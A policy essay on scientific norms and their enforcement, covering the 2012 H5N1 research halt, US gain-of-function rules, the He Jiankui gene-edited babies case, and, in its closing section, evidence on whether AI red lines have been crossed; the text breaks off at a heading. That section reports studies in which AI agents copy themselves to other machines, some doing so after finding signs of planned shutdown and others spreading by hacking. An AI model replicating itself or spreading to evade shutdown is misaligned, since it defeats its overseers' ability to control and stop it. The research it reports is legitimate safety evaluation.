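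The halt also required little of researchers. They could continue to study natural H5N1 viruses, and they expected to resume the halted work within two months. Fauci said that they had been uneasy about an open-ended moratorium. More researchers probably signed because the halt was short, and extending it was easier than starting a long one would have been. Organisers can't rely on this twice, because researchers who remember that 60 days became a year may hesitate to sign the next letter.

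Another reason is that academic virologists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing exposes the breach. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, raising the chance of being caught from one in four to near certainty cuts the loss needed to deter a cheat from 8 to about 2. Colleagues' anger and a refused grant might together amount to a loss of that size.

Someone willing to wait could have done the work in secret and published it later with a false date. More importantly, the reasoning fails for anyone who can benefit from results without publishing them, such as a weapons programme or an AI company that trains a forbidden model and uses it only internally.

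### How far the halt reached into China

Chen Hualan, who directed China's national reference laboratory for bird flu at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute, signed the 2012 letter, as did Guan Yi and Malik Peiris of the University of Hong Kong. Chen also signed *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues that ended the halt. Asilomar had no Chinese participants, so the halt had a wider reach.

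On 2 May 2013 *Science* published a study in which Chen's team combined H5N1 with the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic and found that some of the hybrids spread through the air between guinea pigs. Chen's experiments "were all finished before the hiatus came into effect", according to Nature News' *Scientists Create Hybrid Flu that Can Go Airborne* (2013). The halt prevented the team from testing the hybrids in ferrets, which are a better guide to human flu, according to CIDRAP's *Study* (2013).

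The missing ferret test is the best evidence that the halt constrained anyone in China, because ferret results would have made a stronger paper and Chen's laboratory went without them. However, readers had to rely on the laboratory's own dates for the guinea pig experiments. Nobody outside Harbin could easily have checked those dates, although there is no sign that they were false.

The work still drew fierce criticism. Robert May, a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called it "appallingly irresponsible" (RIA Novosti, 2013). Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, told Dawn that an escaped hybrid could kill between 100,000 and 100 million people. Such a wide range supports the complaint that nobody had done a proper risk assessment.

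David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later took the case against mirror life to other experts, was on the NSABB at the time. He told CIDRAP that having a secure laboratory and stopping during the moratorium did not address the issue. He wanted a wider group to discuss such experiments before anyone did them. The halt had never required such a discussion, so Chen's team could keep every promise in the letter and still publish work that many of its critics thought nobody should do.

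Other experts defended the paper. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the findings justified the risks and that the laboratory's precautions matched American guidelines. Jeremy Farrar, who ran an Oxford research unit in Vietnam, called the work remarkable but wanted all laboratories doing such research to meet a common international standard. The argument did not divide along national lines, since Wain-Hobson objected to Fouchier's and Kawaoka's studies on the same grounds.

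The halt is therefore encouraging evidence about Chinese scientists, but only weak evidence about rival states. Nothing suggests that Beijing wanted these experiments done in 2012, so Chen did not have to choose between her colleagues abroad and her government. By the time her paper appeared, a different bird flu, H7N9, was spreading in China, and her team had put H5N1 aside to work on it.

### From voluntary halt to federal ban

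Fouchier had hoped to prevent government action, but he only delayed it. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the NIH began accepting proposals again, with extra review for any that would make a virus more dangerous (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017).

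A White House policy of May 2024 combined the separate rules for dual-use research and for enhanced pathogens. Universities spent a year preparing for it. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Meanwhile, the NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern", which include China, and in countries with weak oversight. It suspended such projects elsewhere.

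The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, took more than fourteen months. It is dated 20 July 2026 and sorts research into four groups.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
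| Potential gain-of-function: work that "could potentially" have such an outcome | Allowed if a new federal review board finds that it is not in the first group |
| Any life science research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |

The first group includes the creation of mirror organisms, so the scientists who warned about mirror life now have the backing of a major public funder. A project on mirror ribosomes with a purely medical aim would probably not be banned. Purely computational work also remains eligible for funding unless it involves an entity of concern, though the White House is to set up a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

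Enforcement is far stronger than anything the flu researchers had. Scientists must state in writing whether their project is covered, and their institution must certify the application under penalty of law. If a project unexpectedly enters the prohibited group, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. Offenders can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

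Audits at that rate would catch at most one cheat in four, so the penalty has to be heavy. Losing federal money for five years would be enough to deter most university laboratories, but it would not deter a company that takes no federal money.

### What scientists object to

The American Society for Microbiology argues that the policy defines its categories so broadly that it will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than ban the work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, an infection control consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would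 choose its members.

The complaint about wording is harder to dismiss because people who want tighter rules also make it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some of them fear vague language will make it less clear which studies the government will support. By contrast, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health preparedness agency, describes the policy as replacing several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard".

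It is a single standard, but an unclear one. Earlier American rules applied to a list of pathogens, whereas this one covers any harmful biological agent and is based on the consequences of the research. Whether a grant is banned or only reviewed depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" of an outcome and work that "could potentially" produce it. One of the seven outcomes is altering the range of animals that an agent can infect, which virologists routinely do when they adapt a human virus to grow in mice. Most such work would presumably pass because it could not seriously harm society, but the NSABB split 12 to 6 on that kind of judgement.

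A list misses whatever nobody thought to include, so a broad rule is probably better for a field that changes quickly, but it needs worked examples. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and gave the institutions until January 2027 to set up their own review panels. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that work already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements.

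### Private and foreign money

The 2012 dispute had already shown that a funder's control does not extend to work it does not fund. Kawaoka and Fouchier had signed the same letters and studied the same virus. When the halt ended, Kawaoka had to wait for new American rules, but Fouchier planned to resume part of his work within weeks because the NIH did not fund that part.

The July 2026 policy partly closes this gap in the United States. A university that takes federal life science money must now report gain-of-function work that other sources pay for, though the policy doesn't forbid that work. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, but refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal money. A separate programme regulates who may hold listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. According to the policy,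 stopping all such research would take a new law. It leaves the question of private funding to a working group.

The United States can restrict research abroad only by withholding support it would otherwise have given. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 that involved adding functions to organisms or removing functions from them. About half had an author with an American affiliation. Most of this research is harmless, so the figure doesn't measure the American share of dangerous work, but it gives a sense of how much biology happens without American involvement.

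The ban on funding research in countries of concern tightens this limit. It keeps American money out of laboratories that Washington cannot supervise, which is a reasonable aim after years of argument over who funded what. But a grant also gives the funder some say over a foreign laboratory and regular reports on its work. NIH money gave American officials both in Rotterdam. The policy "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it, but in China the United States has now given up the only means of influence that had worked on a foreign laboratory.

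## Finding and answering a breach: the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Three years earlier, a summit convened by American, British and Chinese academies had concluded that such an experiment would be irresponsible. No breach of the recombinant DNA moratorium or the H5N1 halt is known, so this case is much better evidence of what happens when a scientist ignores a norm his colleagues thought they shared.

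Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, and a child born from them can pass the change on to their own children. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley showed how to turn CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, into a gene-editing tool, which made such changes far easier. CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, or edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), this makes it virtually impossible to know before a pregnancy whether the rest are sound.

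### The norm before the breach

The US academies of science and medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the 2015 summit in Washington. Two of the 12 organising committee members worked at Chinese Academy institutes, and another was Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. In its closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the committee accepted editing embryos for research but said that nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The committee wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. The presidents of all the host academies, including the Chinese one, welcomed the statement, according to the Royal Society's *International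 Gene Editing Summit* (2015).

The committee deliberately avoided the words "ban" and "moratorium", as Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported at the time. It also didn't say who would decide that a consensus existed, or whether it had to be national or worldwide. Each country kept the final say over what happened on its territory.

In February 2017 a committee of the US academies made the conditions more specific but dropped the requirement for broad societal consensus. It concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. In *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, the fullest account of the affair, Cohen (2019) points out that the committee called its criteria "necessarily vague" and preferred national regulation and professional self-regulation to an international ban.

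A scientist who wanted permission could read that list as permission. The table compares some of the main criteria with the Shenzhen experiment, which aimed to protect children from HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells.

| Criterion in 2017 | What He Jiankui could claim | Why the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| A serious disease and no reasonable alternative | HIV is serious, and the families had suffered discrimination | Washing the fathers' sperm already kept the virus from the children |
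| A change to a common and harmless gene variant | Some people naturally lack a working CCR5 gene | The twins' edits did not match the natural variant |
| Good evidence about the risks | His team had edited mice, monkeys and discarded human embryos | He had listed unsolved safety problems himself |
| Strict oversight | A hospital ethics committee had approved the work | Chinese investigators concluded that the approval was forged |
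| As much openness as privacy allows | The trial was in China's official registry | The entry appeared only after the birth |

He Jiankui applied for ethical approval at a Shenzhen hospital on 7 March 2017, three weeks after the American report came out. The timing suggests the report encouraged him, but I doubt it misled him.

Five weeks before applying, He Jiankui had told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Nobody could have solved those problems in five weeks. He knew the norm well enough to state it to the people who had written it, but the vague criteria gave him an excuse to go ahead.

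### Who knew beforehand

Recruitment began openly enough that two outsiders attended. On 10 June 2017 two couples came to He Jiankui's university to discuss the consent forms. Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate at Rice University in Houston, and Yu Jun, a co-founder of the Beijing Genomics Institute, were also at the meeting. Six more couples enrolled later. In April 2018 He Jiankui told several associates that a woman was pregnant, and the twins were born that October.

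Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. According to Cohen, the list includes leading scientists in both countries, business executives, at least one Chinese politician and some of the people who wrote the 2017 report.

The Americans reacted in different ways. Stephen Quake of Stanford, who had supervised He Jiankui's postdoctoral work, advised against the experiment, then urged him to get proper ethical approval. Quake replied to news of the pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" The Stanford Daily's *Stanford professor denies involvement in assisting postdoc in gene-editing babies* (2019) describes emails in which He Jiankui kept Quake informed of milestones. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, warned that the experiment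 put the child's health at risk and asked not to be kept "in the loop". The Associated Press' *Chinese scientist He Jiankui told US Nobelist about gene-edited babies* revealed that Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, approached investors for a proposed business in "genetic medical tourism".

Nobody is known to have alerted a regulator or the public. If 60 people had each independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. At 1% each, it would still have been 45%. This treats all 60 as equally likely to report, although some learned late and others only had suspicions. Even so, it suggests that each person was very unlikely to report or that they stayed silent for shared reasons, and probably both are true. Most heard the news privately from a colleague or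 business partner, so reporting him meant betraying a confidence. Several had already told him they disagreed, which may have felt like enough.

They also had no obvious place to report him. An American professor who suspected a Chinese colleague could have written to a university, a ministry or a newspaper, but without knowing whether the experiment was illegal. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who tried to talk He Jiankui out of it, told Cohen that people had not been clear what to do. But one expert quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) said that staying quiet breached an ethical duty, though not a legal one.

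Accounts still differ on how much the Stanford scientists knew. The Inquirer reported that Hurlbut, Quake and their colleague Matthew Porteus knew or strongly suspected what He Jiankui intended. Hurlbut said he was never told of a plan to create pregnancies. Stanford's review found that none of the three had taken part in the research or had financial ties to it, according to Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*. That finding does not settle whether they should have told someone, which matters for a norm that depends on colleagues to report breaches.

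Deem's involvement appears to have been deeper. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams relays reports that Deem was listed as the final author on the manuscript sent to *Nature* and regularly received data on the research subjects. Deem's lawyers deny this. Rice University opened an ethics investigation, and Deem left in 2020.

The fertility doctors and the obstetrician were best placed to stop the experiment, but they may not have known about it. The manuscript did not name them, and MIT Technology Review could not establish whether they had understood what they were helping to do.

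### How the experiment came to light

He Jiankui had always planned to go public. He and Ferrell intended to publish a paper and give the Associated Press an exclusive story at the same time, a month or two after the second international summit, which was due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018. But He Jiankui had described the project in China's official clinical trial registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found the entry and published a story early on 26 November. The Associated Press then released its account of the births, and He Jiankui and Ferrell posted five unfinished videos on YouTube.

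The reporters therefore brought forward an announcement by a month or two, using information that the culprit himself had posted. They exposed him 17 months after the first couples signed up, too late to protect the twins. If he had wanted healthy customers more than scientific fame, he would have had no reason to register the trial, hire a publicist or write a paper.

Publication also exposes forbidden influenza work, as the H5N1 dispute showed, but only after the experiment. That delay may be tolerable when the pathogen stays in a freezer, but a pregnancy is harder to undo, and a third child was born in 2019 to another couple in the trial. A registry can prevent harm only if someone with the power to intervene reads the entries before the work begins.

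### The response in China and Hong Kong

More than 120 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment on the day the news broke. In a signed statement on the social network Weibo, they called it crazy and warned of damage to the reputation of Chinese research. The National Health Commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and He Jiankui's university all criticised him and said they had known nothing about the experiment.

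The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had invited He Jiankui to speak before they knew about the babies. Some of them questioned him privately and decided to let him present his work. About 400 people attended his talk and more than a million watched it online. David Baltimore, the American biologist who chaired the summit, then told the audience that the experiment was irresponsible and that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who was also on the organising committee, write that the 2015 statement had guided their response. Because that standard already existed, He Jiankui could not plausibly claim that the organisers had invented one on the spot.

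Investigators in Guangdong province said in January 2019 that He Jiankui had raised his own money, dodged supervision, forged an ethical review and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the volunteers with HIV. His university dismissed him the same day. Cohen notes that the authorities released no proof of these accusations and involved no outsiders in the inquiry.

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The offence was practising medicine without a licence, because no Chinese criminal law covered germline editing. Health ministry rules from 2003 forbade the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but the penalties were weak. The prosecutors relied on an existing law, as Dutch officials did when they used an export licence to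 control Ron Fouchier's influenza paper.

China then closed the gap in its law. Its civil code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law, respect ethics and avoid harm to health and the public interest. A criminal law amendment that took effect two months later made it an offence to implant a gene-edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In July 2024 the science ministry issued ethics guidance that rules out clinical research on germline editing for now. These measures support the 2015 norm much more firmly than the scientists who wrote it could have.

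### Whether the norm or the state did the enforcing

The state did more than other scientists to stop He Jiankui, by detaining and imprisoning him. Condemnation ended his standing among scientists, but Hou's *Fertility Clinics Sought Advice from Scientist Who CRISPRed Babies* reports that a clinic in Dubai and others still asked for his help with embryo editing after the announcement. His colleagues' disapproval could not have stopped him from accepting.

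The norm still affected what the state did. It gave Chinese scientists an existing basis for condemning the experiment within hours, and their reaction made it harder for the authorities to treat the twins as a national triumph. The government might have been tempted to defend He Jiankui because public programmes had supported his career. He launched his sequencing company, Direct Genomics, with a reported $6 million from a Shenzhen scheme to attract researchers, and he had joined the government's Thousand Talents scheme. We can't know whether Beijing would have punished him without the outcry, but the sequence of events suggests that the outcry mattered.

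Beijing also had little reason to protect He Jiankui. His experiment embarrassed the country, had no military value and produced nothing that the state needed. The Soviet biological weapons programme was the opposite case, in which the government itself wanted the forbidden work. He's imprisonment is good evidence that China will punish a breach that damages its interests, but it doesn't show how China would respond to one that serves them.

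Foreigners also had to take the official account on trust. The trial was closed, the evidence stayed secret, and the finding that one man, He Jiankui, had deceived everyone was convenient for the institutions around him. The Harvard geneticist George Church said that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". Foreigners could see that China had imposed a penalty but could not check whether it had punished everyone responsible.

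Tougher laws have not improved detection much. In March 2025 a team in Shanghai injected gene editors into the spinal cord of a girl with a rare genetic disorder, and she died within days. The team was treating an existing child, not editing the germline, so it broke none of the summit statements. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) recounts that the team later published its preclinical findings in *Nature* without mentioning her death. Her death became public when *Science* ran an investigation in July 2026, about 16 months after she died.

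Officials again responded quickly once journalists had reported the case. A Shanghai government inquiry confirmed the main findings in November, and the authorities fired two researchers and disciplined others, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). The investigators found that the scientists had failed to flag warning signs in monkeys. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) adds that the girl's condition was not life-threatening. Qiu reports a second undisclosed death in a different trial, and several researchers told her that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to report such events. This evidence suggests that the state can punish severely but still often relies on reporters to find violations.

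### Denis Rebrikov's plans in Russia

In June 2019, while He Jiankui was awaiting trial, the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he might do the same thing and implant embryos with a disabled CCR5 gene, possibly before the end of the year. His genome-editing laboratory was at the Kulakov centre in Moscow, Russia's largest state fertility clinic. Rebrikov planned to work with women whose HIV did not respond well to drugs, since they were more likely to infect their children.

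Rebrikov soon turned to inherited deafness. If both parents are deaf because each has two faulty copies of the same gene, every child they conceive will inherit the condition, so doctors cannot select an embryo without it. Rebrikov's medical case for editing was therefore better than He Jiankui's. Critics replied that deafness isn't life-threatening and that the risks of editing were still unknown.

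Russian law left it unclear whether anyone could forbid Rebrikov's plan. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general urged regulators everywhere not to allow further work of this kind until its implications had been properly considered. That autumn the Russian health ministry endorsed the WHO's position and said that approving gene-edited babies would be premature. Rebrikov had said he would not proceed without official permission. He continued to edit eggs and embryos in the laboratory, and there is no sign that he ever started a pregnancy.

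Because Rebrikov announced his plans and asked for approval first, he was easier to stop than He Jiankui. Scientists, the WHO and the ministry had several months to object, and the ministry had little to gain by approving. Still, a norm led by scientists did reach a rival state before a breach. The WHO carried it from the summits to a government that had hosted none of them, so Russian officials could refuse Rebrikov without appearing to take orders from American scientists.

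### A moratorium or a pathway

At the end of the Hong Kong summit, the organisers condemned the experiment and repeated that clinical use was irresponsible. More surprisingly, they also wrote in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, with standards for evidence, the accuracy of edits and the competence of practitioners.

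Other scientists thought this was the wrong reaction to a breach. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of germline editing. Four of them worked in China, and four had served on the 2015 organising committee, including Berg and Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute, a leading genetics centre in Massachusetts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that they also wanted an international framework for later experiments. They suggested a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow clinical use. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted others and established that its society broadly agreed.

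The two camps agreed that nobody should implant an edited embryo yet, but they disagreed about how a list of conditions would affect an ambitious scientist. Supporters of a moratorium thought He Jiankui had treated the conditions as a checklist and that only a plain "no" would remove that excuse. Supporters of a pathway feared that a halt would be hard to lift and doubted it would stop anyone willing to forge an ethics form. They also thought responsible researchers needed to know what evidence to collect.

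I find the case for a moratorium stronger, though for a narrower reason than its supporters gave. He Jiankui knew his colleagues would disapprove, so clearer wording would probably not have stopped him, but it might have changed what the sixty people around him did. Quake advised him to go through the proper ethical channels, which was reasonable advice if approval was possible in principle. Under an agreed halt, no approval could have made the experiment acceptable, and anyone who heard about it would have known it was a breach.

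Waiting also does little harm. Undark cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders which found that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit, because most couples at risk can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. A 2020 report by the American academies and the Royal Society estimated that there might be up to 200 couples in India certain to pass on beta thalassemia, a blood disorder. There might be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all carry the mutations for sickle cell disease. These families have a real claim to help, but the same report found it "difficult to envision" a way of checking every cell in an embryo before implanting it, so gene editing could not yet have helped them safely.

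The WHO concentrated on detection. In July 2021, an expert committee it had set up after the scandal recommended a global registry of human genome editing research and a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered or unsafe work. The registry draws on existing trial registries, so it will miss anyone who doesn't register. Its value depends on funders, journals and ethics committees refusing to deal with unregistered research, so that a missing entry becomes a warning sign. The reporting channel addresses the failure of 2018 more directly, because a worried colleague would no longer have to guess which foreign office to write to. Someone would still have to investigate the report, however, and the WHO cannot inspect a clinic without the host government's consent.

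The third summit, held in London in March 2023 by organisers from 11 countries, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts to create edited babies when they wrote their retrospective, but they were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". Their caution seems right to me, because Chinese criminal law, He Jiankui's sentence and the difficulty of doing the procedure well could each explain the lack of known attempts. They also acknowledge that the scientific community cannot monitor the whole world.

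In May 2025 two professional societies and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a gene-therapy industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly treat existing patients and could lose public trust if another embryo experiment went wrong, much as Stanley Cohen feared for plasmid research in 1974. They estimated that the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade", in which case the moratorium would delay nobody. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who now advises an embryo-editing company, thought in mid-2025 that the technology might be ready for patients in three to five years. If she is right, the moratorium would start to delay treatment around 2030.

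### Companies and their choice of country in 2026

Until recently, the people most likely to make gene-edited babies were academics who wanted recognition. Several companies now want to develop embryo editing as a business and are choosing where to do it.

| Company | Stated purpose | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Correcting severe genetic conditions | San Francisco, with the United Arab Emirates under consideration for research |
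| Bootstrap Bio | Wider access to genetic technology, including for height and intelligence | United States, with Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, under consideration for trials on adults |
| Origin Genomics | Correcting severe inherited diseases | New York, and only the United States |

Preventive attracted the most attention after *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that it was secretly working towards the birth of an edited child. Its backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Long said on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive's executives had privately claimed to have found an interested couple. She also said that embryo editing is legal in the United Arab Emirates. Lucas Harrington, the company's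 co-founder, denies the claim about the couple and says there will be no baby until research has shown that the procedure is safe.

In the United States, the barrier is a provision of about 100 words that Congress attaches to the annual spending bill. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves an edited embryo, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. The provision lapses with each budget, so opponents get a new chance every year to have it dropped. A House subcommittee chairman removed it from a draft in 2019 but agreed to restore it after hearing from colleagues, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). The spending bill for 2027, which keeps the provision, passed on 4 June, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026).

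Cathy Tie, who founded Origin Genomics and was once married to He Jiankui, has promised to stay in the country. But *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, reports that she sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal barrier. Origin Genomics said at its launch that an independent ethics board would oversee its research. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is for now testing its methods on cells in New York.

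Patents can also restrict germline editing. The Broad Institute licenses base editing and prime editing, two newer methods that change DNA without fully cutting it and so make fewer mistakes. Its licences prohibit human germline modification. Non-profit and government laboratories do not need a licence for internal research, but companies do. This prohibition may be a more durable obstacle than the spending bill if the institute keeps the clause and is prepared to sue abroad.

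The technical and social barriers are both weakening. In June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described fears that others would take the work further. A 2026 column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who privately favour a more liberal approach but are too timid to speak up, and the columnist thinks they have He Jiankui's fate in mind. If so, his punishment still deters people, but it may also be hiding how much support the norm has lost.

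A company that moved to a permissive country would be harder to catch than He Jiankui was. It would have paying customers and no need to publish, and an edited baby looks like any other. To confirm the edit, an investigator would probably need DNA from the child and both parents, and the parents would have strong reasons to refuse. Detection would then depend on embryologists, nurses and investors reporting what they knew. In 2018 about sixty people knew or suspected what He was doing, and none of them is known to have reported it.

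## Checking whether the AI red lines have been kept

Once reporters found He Jiankui's trial, nobody disputed that he had broken a norm. The five red lines that IDAIS proposed in Beijing in March 2024 are harder to check. Three of them prohibit AI systems from having certain abilities, and a developer can build a system with one of those abilities without anyone, including the developer, noticing.

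The table treats the red lines as a norm that applied to every developer. It lists copying and improvement separately, though the statement put them under one heading.

| Red line | What a breach would look like | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A system can set up a working copy of itself without human approval and help | Systems have crossed it in laboratory tests, if the wording is taken literally |
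| Improvement | A system can build a better version of itself without human approval and help | No verdict is possible until someone defines "approval" |
| Power seeking | A system acquires access or resources that nobody gave it | OpenAI's models crossed it in July 2026 |
| Weapon development | A system makes someone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction | Unresolved, because developers cannot rule it out |
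| Cyberattacks | A system can carry out a very damaging attack with nobody directing it | Some systems have very probably crossed it |
| Deception | A system can consistently mislead testers about the other lines | Nobody has shown it, and a test might miss it |

### Replication

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the replication line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports their tests of two models anyone can download, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials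 and Qwen in nine. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to clear an obstacle.

A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), followed in March 2025. The researchers gave 32 systems ten trials each. Each system had to log in to a second, virtual machine and move its own code and weights there (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). It then had to install missing software, some of which the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements, and start the copy. A researcher greeted the copy to see whether it answered. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times. One of the eleven was small enough to run on a personal computer. Judging by the models' release dates, the ability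 may have existed by June 2024, three months after the Beijing statement.

Failing all ten trials doesn't prove that a system is unable to copy itself. A system that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so some of the 21 that never succeeded may have the ability too. The success rates are also rough, since seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

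OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their flagship models could complete only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests failed to draw out what the models could do, but complain that the companies published too little about their methods for anyone to be sure. The tasks also differed. The Fudan team gave its systems the login details for the second machine, while DeepMind's task involved a commercial cloud service and OpenAI's a Bitcoin wallet. The team left out the two companies' flagships because a copy of a model that runs only on its owner's servers would stop when the owner switched those servers off.

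*Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, an essay on the 2024 study, calls the self-replication task "rather trivial", since copying files and checking for errors is ordinary work for such models, but accepts that the researchers plausibly showed the ability. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a stricter standard, under which a model must also earn money and use it to obtain computing power.

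The Beijing wording favours the Fudan researchers, because it requires "explicit human approval and assistance" and the researchers gave only approval, by ordering the copying. If the signers meant only copying that nobody had asked for, the main Fudan tests are irrelevant.

Other tests come closer to that concern. The 2025 Fudan study includes cases in which a system doing unrelated work found signs that people intended to shut it down, then copied itself without being told to. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) both gave agents realistic work under pressure and never told them to replicate. The latter tested more than 20 agents and found the risk to be widespread. But ordinary server software also starts more copies automatically when a service is overloaded, so a tester would need to know whether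 the operator would have objected.

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By May, Palisade Research, an American safety group, had demonstrated agents that broke into other machines in a test environment instead of renting them. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* puts their success rate at 81%, up from 6% a year earlier. According to Euronews, the researchers think such attacks would be harder to stop, because shutting down one infected computer would leave the other copies running. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the result more as an advance in hacking tools than as a sign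 of AI escaping human control.

Taken literally, the red line on replication lasted less than a year. The Fudan papers do not seem to have drawn a protest like the one Chinese scientists made against He Jiankui. One reason may be that the ability to replicate comes with general capability. In the 2025 study, models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often (the correlation was 0.69). A developer could have complied only by holding back a generally capable model, which few scientists were asking for in 2024.

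### Improvement

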